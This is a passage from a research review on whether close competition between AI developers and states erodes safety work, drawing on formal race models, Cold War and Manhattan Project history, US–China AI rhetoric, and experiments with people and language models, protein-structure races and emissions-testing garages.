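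China may not want to race or attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to put it to better use. Such a follower has little reason to cut corners to win, and in Choi and colleagues' model of two firms, the follower also learns from the leader's mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise finds that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, but warns that it may start if it believes the United States is.

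Several proposals aim to make losing an AI race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race. It would do so partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' military uses of AI. A state that could withstand losing would have lower enmity in the sense used here, and so less reason to take risks. Withstanding a loss should be easier for a large economy, which can afford spare data centers and several lines of defense.

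Rivals may also cooperate because they face the same dangers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require visible differences between the two, for instance in hardware or watermarks. Members would have a commercial reason to comply if outsiders lost access to valuable markets. This would give large economies more influence over the rules, since they have the largest markets to close.

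Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thinks it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. But he argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace matter more for peace than the pace itself. A leader convinced that a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has the same motive to rush or to attack whether or not the advantage is real.

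## When rivals only believe they are equal

A leader can use its lead for safety only if it knows it has one. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the capability gap divided by enmity, and the leader sets it using the gap it believes it has. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the true gap is 0.4. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.1 chooses 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent. It gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would also have won at the higher safety level.

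A leader that makes the opposite mistake and overestimates its lead can lose the race. If the true gap is 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a laggard that sees this can win with a level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster is then about 30 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had known the truth. Even the leader is better off, with an expected payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.20. But a government that thinks mainly about winning will fear overestimating its lead more than underestimating it, and will prefer to assume that the race is close.

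### What happens when rivals learn the truth

Armstrong and colleagues find that accurate information often makes a race less safe. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. As before, µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities, so a high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

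| Enmity and µ | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose from making its own system dangerous. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, and a dangerous team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities as well, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, which is more common than both teams being weak. Two random teams have a 1 percent chance of both being in the bottom tenth of the range and a 19 percent chance of being within a tenth of the range of each other.

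Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this set-up but add luck, which matters less as decisiveness *m* rises. They find that when states learn a rival's capability, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety drastically to win if it is narrow. Solving their model for an enmity of 0.5 gives these risks of disaster when both states know the gap.

| Known gap | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
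| 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 58% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 29% | 20% |

Discovering a close rival does limited harm when luck matters a great deal, because cutting safety then adds little to the chance of winning, but the discovery is disastrous when luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. In one of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information becomes safer at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

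The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. As *m* grows without limit, the leader in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also chooses Δ/*e*, and Armstrong and colleagues also find public information safer than private when enmity and µ are low. In practice, the effect of publishing capabilities depends mainly on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. If they are right, publishing capabilities should help most at the start and could become dangerous near the end.

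Rivals can misjudge each other's caution as well as capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. A false belief that a rival is reckless should have the same effect.

But neither paper studies false beliefs directly. In both models, uninformed states know the true odds of every possible gap, though not the gap itself. Real governments can misjudge the gap in a consistent direction. If fear makes rivals seem more evenly matched than they are, revealing the true gap has a benefit that neither model includes.

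### A German bomb that nobody was building

The United States began its atomic bomb project because of such a fear, though the fear was of being behind Germany rather than level with it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following April Germany had a secret nuclear project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had already thought of the chain reaction, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. They had no way of knowing how far the Germans had got.

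The American effort began slowly after the warning. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes three years in which a badly run committee with few resources managed it. The United States spent $15 million in that time and $1.8 billion in the next three years.

By then Germany had mostly dropped out. *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Germany's decision in June 1942 not to attempt a full bomb program. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a fission explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The shortages suggest that economic size would have been a useful clue, since Germany could not easily afford what the United States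 was doing.

American scientists had the same worry about the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay development to allow time for more calculations and tests. Teller and Emil Konopinski later concluded, in a report quoted in *forestalling atmospheric ignition*, that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and his colleagues still worried until after the first test. But in an interview reproduced in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Hans Bethe said he hadn't even thought about the problem at the test. The essay defends the physicists for checking, and also mentions Ord's criticism that the calculations could have contained a mistake.

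The German case is good evidence that a false belief can speed up a dangerous technology, but weaker evidence that such a belief reduces safety work, because the scientists did investigate the worst risk they could think of. It is also harder to argue that they accepted the remaining risk out of fear of Germany, because the project went ahead with the test ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

### The missile gap

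In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many American officials concluded that it would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. The table combines forecasts made in 1960 with the true numbers, from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and from *Are you really in a race?*

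| | ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Soviet, Air Force forecast | about 200 |
| Soviet, CIA forecast | about 100 |
| Soviet, Army and Navy forecast | about 50 |
| Soviet, actual | 4 |
| American, actual | about 40 |

The United States was ahead throughout. Part of the error came from counting what the Soviet Union could build instead of what it was likely to build, which the Defense Department began to estimate only in January 1960. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel of historians and a former intelligence officer, Fred Kaplan recalled an earlier "bomber gap" that rested partly on economic evidence, the floor space of Soviet aircraft factories. The CIA's economists then corrected the estimate by showing that the factories couldn't be producing so many bombers. Analysts who still believed in a Soviet build-up decided that the missing bombers must be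 missiles, and kept the same figure of 500.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by claiming to produce missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead. But the historian Timothy Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, told the panel that they knew they were behind, feared an American attack and bluffed to prevent one. Naftali's version fits the missile numbers much better. It also shows how a weak rival's attempt to protect itself by seeming equal or stronger can backfire. Khrushchev's bluff gave the United States a reason to widen its real lead.

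The United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird, and by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs. Kaplan thought this might have led the Soviet Union to match the build-up, though he added that others think it would have done so anyway. The United States accepted the risk of a larger and faster nuclear arms race. None of these accounts shows that engineers skipped safety work on the missiles to save time, so the case supports only the first half of the argument, that perceived danger leads rivals to move faster.

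By the spring of 1961 senior officials understood that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favor, but correcting the mistake did not reverse its effects. Naftali told the panel that President Kennedy asked why the United States still had to buy so many missiles, and that the answer was largely political. Officials didn't want to risk a Soviet program that might put the United States behind four years later. As a senator, Kennedy had said that in an uncertain age "I want us to err on the side of security."

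Publicizing the truth also alarmed the weaker side. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense announced that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. Naftali believes that Khrushchev, no longer able to bluff, tried to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a wide public gap calms a race, but states can respond only by changing their safety levels, while Khrushchev had other options, such as putting pressure on his rival.

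*Are you really in a race?* adds a case in which the Soviet Union was the mistaken side. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat. Partly for that reason, they built the largest biological weapons program in history. Anthrax leaked from one of the program's laboratories and killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. A false belief about a rival had helped to create the weapon that killed them, though haste may not have caused the accident, because the program would have been dangerous at any speed.

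### How close the race looked after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and came four months after OpenAI's first such model, o1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks concluded that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on developers. Dario Amodei instead concluded from R1 that the United States needed stronger export controls. So a belief that the race is close doesn't by itself determine whether a government spends less on safety or tries to slow its rival.

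In practice, many American officials have used the AI race to argue for speed. The administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for "global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements by senior officials. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement is unusually direct evidence, since he explicitly weighs speed against safety and chooses speed. In the spring of 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

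These officials don't all have the same race in mind. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese. That race is partly economic, so a rival with weaker but cheaper models could still be close.

Whether a capability gap is small also depends on how long safety work takes. If full safety adds twelve months to development, the average Chinese lag of seven months is a gap of 0.58, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model can be completely safe. If the leader judges the gap by the four months between o1 and R1, it accepts a 33 percent risk. But if full safety adds three years, even the seven-month lead leaves a risk of 61 percent. The leader would then be right to consider the race close when deciding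 how much time it can spend on safety. That wouldn't mean it should cut corners, since it could also seek an agreement.

### Who gains from a close race

During the missile gap, the Air Force made the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles and stood to receive the largest budgets, while the Democrats could accuse a Republican president of weakness. Many people who warn of a close AI race also have something to gain. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of requests including looser copyright rules for training data.

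Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China, and both won large contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to limit rules at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle.

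Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, as many did in the 1950s, and critics have commitments too. The Transformer article, for example, was by someone who was writing a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of race rhetoric. The better test is whether people would accept evidence that the gap was wide. The Air Force was slow to do so even after satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union had shown few missiles.

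### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race was dangerous even if no race existed, because it could discourage cooperation and lead others to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, writing in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

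Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma. One state invests in AI to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and invests too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to invest. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that talk of an "AI Cold War" comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as central to national security because it has both military and civilian uses.

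Believing that a rival is racing can make it race. This differs from a mistake about the gap between rivals, since believing that the Soviet Union had 200 missiles did not give it any. The belief that a rival is racing is hard to correct when rivals hide their progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes it harder for two firms to keep to a cautious pace.

There is little direct evidence that rhetoric has had this effect on China. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the release of the AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible route to corner-cutting, in which one country's rhetoric weakens safety advocates in the other.

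### The competition that does exist

The best reply to the critics is that much of the competition doesn't depend on talk. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson themselves accept that an American lead is worth having, and deny only that it would be permanent or decisive, partly because rivals copy advances so quickly.

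Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. They also underestimated the Soviet satellite program before Sputnik, and President Eisenhower gave the American program little priority. The United States launched its own satellite only four months after Sputnik, so the race was close, and it sped up when Americans found out how close it was. A policy of assuming that no rival is racing would have failed here.

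The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Its main national AI plan doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, but its latest five-year plan promises to "explore development paths" toward general AI. Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. According to Transformer, Zhipu has raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A small gap between Chinese and American models is evidence of what China could do, but not of what it is trying to do, and the same was true of the Soviet missiles. A government effort to concentrate the country's computing power would be a better sign of a state-led race to AGI, but as of May 2026 Transformer had found no concerted move in that direction.

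## Experiments on being ahead and behind

Researchers study artificial races, where they can record every choice people make, because nobody can observe how much testing a real AI developer would do if its rival were a little closer or further behind. The experiments so far concern a player's position in the race, which corresponds to the capability gap. None gives one player a larger economy than the other.

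### A race for two pounds

The experiment closest to an AI race is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. People recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between the safe and unsafe moves described earlier, worth 1 and 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earns 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

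A winner that made unsafe moves can suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that moved unsafely half the time has a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players who tie face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would influence how safely they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time.

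The two planned groups, at 60 and 90 percent risk, behaved the same, which fits poorly with the theory behind the game. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled developers who copy one another, as Cimpeanu and colleagues later did. At this game's speeds, and with the prize close, unsafe work wins out in the model up to a risk of 78 percent, so the model would predict a difference between the two groups.

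Participants also gave up a lot of money. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always move safely can expect 59 points each, and two who always move unsafely can expect only 6.8. At this level, the loser can even expect more points than the winner. Against a rival that always moves unsafely, a player who moves safely once and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and can expect 16.6 points, compared with about 11.8 for the winner.

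### How much falling behind mattered

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest was that people tended to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. In their fullest regression, an opponent's unsafe move raises the chance that a player who has just moved safely will move unsafely next. If that chance would have been 50 percent after a safe move by the opponent, it is 65 percent after an unsafe one.

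Some of this apparent copying may arise because two reckless people happen to be paired, and both would often move unsafely whether or not they responded to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis allows for differences between pairs, and in that analysis an opponent's unsafe move raises the chance of an unsafe move only to 57 percent (p = 0.057).

The evidence on position is weaker still, because the effect depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows sums of coefficients from the fullest regression. A negative total means that players who are further ahead move unsafely less often. The last column uses a baseline in which a tied player has a 50% chance of moving unsafely.

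| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Chance of an unsafe move when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both moved safely | −0.296 | 57% |
| Only the opponent moved unsafely | −0.078 | 52% |
| Only the player moved unsafely | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both moved unsafely | +0.205 | 45% |

Falling behind is associated with more unsafe play in the first row and less in the last two. The first coefficient is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the regression excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). The reversal after a player's own unsafe move comes from an interaction of +0.466, which is more strongly supported (p = 0.011). In simpler regressions with a single effect of position for all four situations, players who are ahead move unsafely slightly more often, but the difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

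So the title overstates the results, which suggest at most that when both players have just been careful, the one who is behind is somewhat more likely to take a risk. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against treating the associations as causal, because both players' earlier choices determine who is ahead.

That problem could also hide a real effect. Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to get ahead, and leaders will look reckless even if being ahead makes people more careful. Separating the effect of being ahead from players' existing recklessness would require giving some players a head start at random, which this experiment didn't do.

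On the other hand, the rules gave laggards an unusually good reason to be unsafe. A player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 points from every unsafe move and risks nothing. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is sure to win a nine-round race loses an average of about 11 points from each unsafe move. If people responded only weakly to being behind under these rules, they might respond even less in a race where a disaster would also hurt the laggard.

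### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compares the models with Fernández Domingos and Han's participants. It also measures how much a player's position and the opponent's last move improve a statistical model's predictions of the player's next choice. The table gives the results for people and six of the language models.

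| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of opponent's last move | Predictive weight of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

The opponent's last move was more than three times as informative as position about people's choices. But the statistical model predicted those choices barely better than chance, so neither factor is a good guide to what someone will do.

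GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves almost as often as people did but, unlike people, it hardly reacted to its opponent. The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more than people did. It chose the unsafe move almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. This strategy also earns a pair the most. At 10 percent, two players who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always being safe. The 43 percent in the table is misleading because both copies were reacting to the same level of risk, which makes it look as though they were reacting to each other.

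Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it moved unsafely 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because unsafe moves put a player in the lead, the same problem as in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano moved unsafely 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position.

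The prompt's description of the executive affected unsafe play far more than being ahead or behind did. Replacing the most cautious description with the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The seven models in the table may have understood the race better, but if a model can't work out that it is behind, its choices can't show the effect of being behind. The results are weak evidence about how people behave, and even weaker evidence about how companies do.

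### Weightlifters a few places behind

Evidence from people competing for large rewards more strongly supports the idea that laggards take risks. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has six attempts and announces a weight before each one. Choosing a heavier weight is a bigger gamble because the lift counts for more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Ranks change a lot during a competition, so the study could compare the same person's choices at different ranks on the same day.

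Lifters took the least risk in first place and the most in sixth. An athlete announced at least 1.8 kilograms more when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place. This fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which laggards gamble only while they can still win.

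Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so taking the larger gamble lowered the sixth-place lifter's chance by only about 2 points.

Lifters also responded to how close their neighboring rivals were. Those with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind announced 1.2 kilograms more than those with close rivals on both sides, while those in the opposite position announced 1.2 kilograms less. So lifters took more risk when they had a place to gain and less when they had one to defend. They also took more risk when over half the field was within 10 kilograms of them, which gives some support to the view that a close contest is more dangerous.

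Leaders took less risk but were more likely to fail at a given weight. The chance of success was at least 10 percent higher in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think leaders choke under pressure, and found that lifters also did worse at the more prestigious events. Caution may therefore protect a leader less than expected.

### When a leader copies the gamble

With only two competitors, a leader may have a reason to gamble too. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had pairs of people choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one of them already ahead. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

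A simple example shows why this correlation matters. Suppose a gamble changes a player's score by a random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero. The leader is ahead by one standard deviation of that amount, and the laggard gambles.

| Leader's choice | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Play safe | 84% |
| Gamble, with unrelated outcomes | 76% |
| Gamble, with a correlation of 0.9 | 99% |

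If the outcomes are unrelated, the leader should play safe. If the correlation is above 0.5, the leader does better by copying the laggard, because their scores then rise or fall together and the leader stays ahead. Two AI developers that skip the same test on similar systems may well succeed or fail together. In that case, if the laggard cuts a corner, the leader has a reason to cut the same one.

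People also copy winners when it doesn't help them. In a tournament experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), most participants chose strategies that were worse than another available strategy, no matter what the others did, and they took more risk as the game went on. The previous winner's choice strongly influenced how much risk the others took. People took less risk when Eriksen and Kvaløy stopped showing them the winners' choices or reduced the number of contestants. This suggests that publishing a successful rival's methods could lead others to copy its recklessness, although it might also reassure rivals who had feared worse.

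Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people took more risk when a smaller share of contestants could win. If the same is true of AI developers, they would take more risk when they expect a single winner than when they expect several companies to share the market.

### Who tries hardest in a patent race

Experiments on patent races measure how much people invest, not how much risk they take. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested the theory in Harris and Vickers's paper of the same name, which predicts that the leader invests more than the laggard and that both invest more as the gap shrinks. The results gave the theory only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the gap mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. Laggards also didn't drop out as the gap widened, so the race never came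 close to a monopoly.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) tests unequal rivals more directly, because the experimenters chose who started ahead and by how much. Tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers. Players who started behind were also less likely to win. These results fit better than Zizzo's with the view that parity speeds up a race, but the unequal starts were in knowledge rather than money.

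The laggards in this experiment made the least effort, while the weightlifters a few places behind took the most risk. These findings are compatible, because effort and risk are different ways to compete. A company that is behind might spend less on research than its rival and still be quicker to release an untested system. A tied company might work harder without cutting any tests. An experiment on AI races therefore has to measure speed and safety separately. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, an unsafe move is always faster and also earns more points, so we can't tell whether a player who chooses it wants to catch up or wants the extra points.

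### An experiment on economic size

An experiment on relative economic size would have to change four things. Players would need unequal budgets. A disaster would need to hurt the rival as well as the player that caused it. Groups would have to make the decisions, since one person doesn't usually decide how much testing a company or government does. Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so some players would also need to play without one, to show how much safety work people choose when they aren't competing.

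One possible design uses teams of three people. Two teams receive 30 tokens between them in each round, split either 15 and 15 or 27 and 3. Each team divides its tokens between speed and testing. Every token spent on speed adds one percentage point to the team's chance of a breakthrough in that round, and the first team with two breakthroughs wins. The chance that a win ends in disaster rises with the share of its tokens the winner spent on speed. For half the pairs, a disaster wipes out both teams' earnings, and for the other half only the winner's. Each team also plays alone, and the measure of corner-cutting is how much less it spends on testing when it faces a rival.

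Some pairs should have 3 tokens each and others 27 each. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a team with 3 tokens tests less because it is poor or because its rival is rich.

To separate economic size from capability, the experimenters could give one team a head start in some equally funded pairs. The head start would leave the other team with the same chance of winning as a team with 3 tokens facing one with 27. If the team that started behind and the poor team tested equally little, economic size would matter only because it changes the chance of winning. If the poor team tested less, being poor would have an effect of its own.

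Comparing the two kinds of disaster would also test Tan's argument that a shared disaster doesn't make rivals more careful. Han and colleagues likewise found that sharing the harm among the developers didn't change their results, but they studied a simulated population, not people.

The main difficulty is likely to be that the effect is small. In the earlier simplified race between a richer and a poorer firm, the shares of their budgets spent on speed differed by 9 percentage points when the richer firm had nine times the other's money, but by only 4 points when it had twice as much. If teams vary as much as Fernández Domingos and Han's participants did, an experiment would need roughly 110 rich and 110 poor teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 9-point difference. For the 4-point difference, it would need about 560 of each, or more than 3,300 people. The American economy is only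 about one and a half times as large as the Chinese one at market exchange rates, so an experiment with a realistic ratio would have to be larger still.

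## Competition and safety in other fields

Biologists, garages, airlines and banks also choose how much care to take while competing with others, and there are records of many thousands of their decisions. Researchers who study these records usually say they are measuring "competition", but the word covers three different causes: a firm may have more rivals, a more closely matched rival, or less money. All three can happen at once when a new airline starts flying an established route. The claim that parity is dangerous in AI is about how closely matched the rivals are, while the closest equivalent to relative economic size in these studies is a firm's financial strength.

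### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and most of the credit goes to the team that publishes a structure first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive calculates or checks how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data, so biologists can't exaggerate the quality of their work.

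Hill and Stein couldn't observe whether a team feared a rival, so they used each protein's features to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, expecting promising proteins to attract more teams. A protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was about 60 percent more likely than one at the 10th to have two teams working on it at once (roughly 10 percent against 6). Teams also finished its structure two and a half months sooner, and the structure's quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

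Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which have much less reason to race. These teams are publicly funded to map a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only a fifth of them.

| Promising protein compared with an unpromising one | University and company labs | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
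| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If promising proteins are harder for both kinds of team, competition accounts for the difference between the columns, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality. The main weakness is that the structural-genomics groups chose smaller and less studied proteins, so the difficulty may not have been the same for both.

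Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that another team was either very unlikely or very likely to be working on something similar. Those told that a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they planned only 3.4 percent less quality control. Scientists in other fields mostly responded in the same direction. Only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it, and people may not do what they say they would. Still, this is direct evidence that perceived competition alone can make people hurry, and it suggests that they shorten their schedules more readily than they cut checks.

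None of these results separates the effect of an extra rival from the effect of a closer one. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist doesn't know whether a rival exists or exactly when it started. If a rival certainly exists and started at most a year earlier or later, finishing one month sooner raises the scientist's chance of being first by 4.2 percentage points. If the rival started at most three months earlier or later, the gain is 16.7 points. Both figures halve if there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival exists. The archive records how often two teams overlapped, which depends on both the number of teams and the closeness of their starts. The main comparisons also don't distinguish rich laboratories from poor ones.

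The biologists rushed even though losing a race was far from ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates that a team that loses a race receives 21 percent fewer citations. Later teams solved many of the rushed structures again and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

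### Garages that test vehicle emissions

New York State relies on private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages can't attract customers with discounts, but they can attract them by passing cars that should fail. Honesty costs garages money because owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and most garages earn far more from repairs than from tests.

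*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. About 93 percent of cars passed, and the table shows how much each additional rival changed that rate.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival, in percentage points |
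|---|---|
| All garages | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, easier to pass by cheating | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later, harder to pass by cheating | 0.00 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 |
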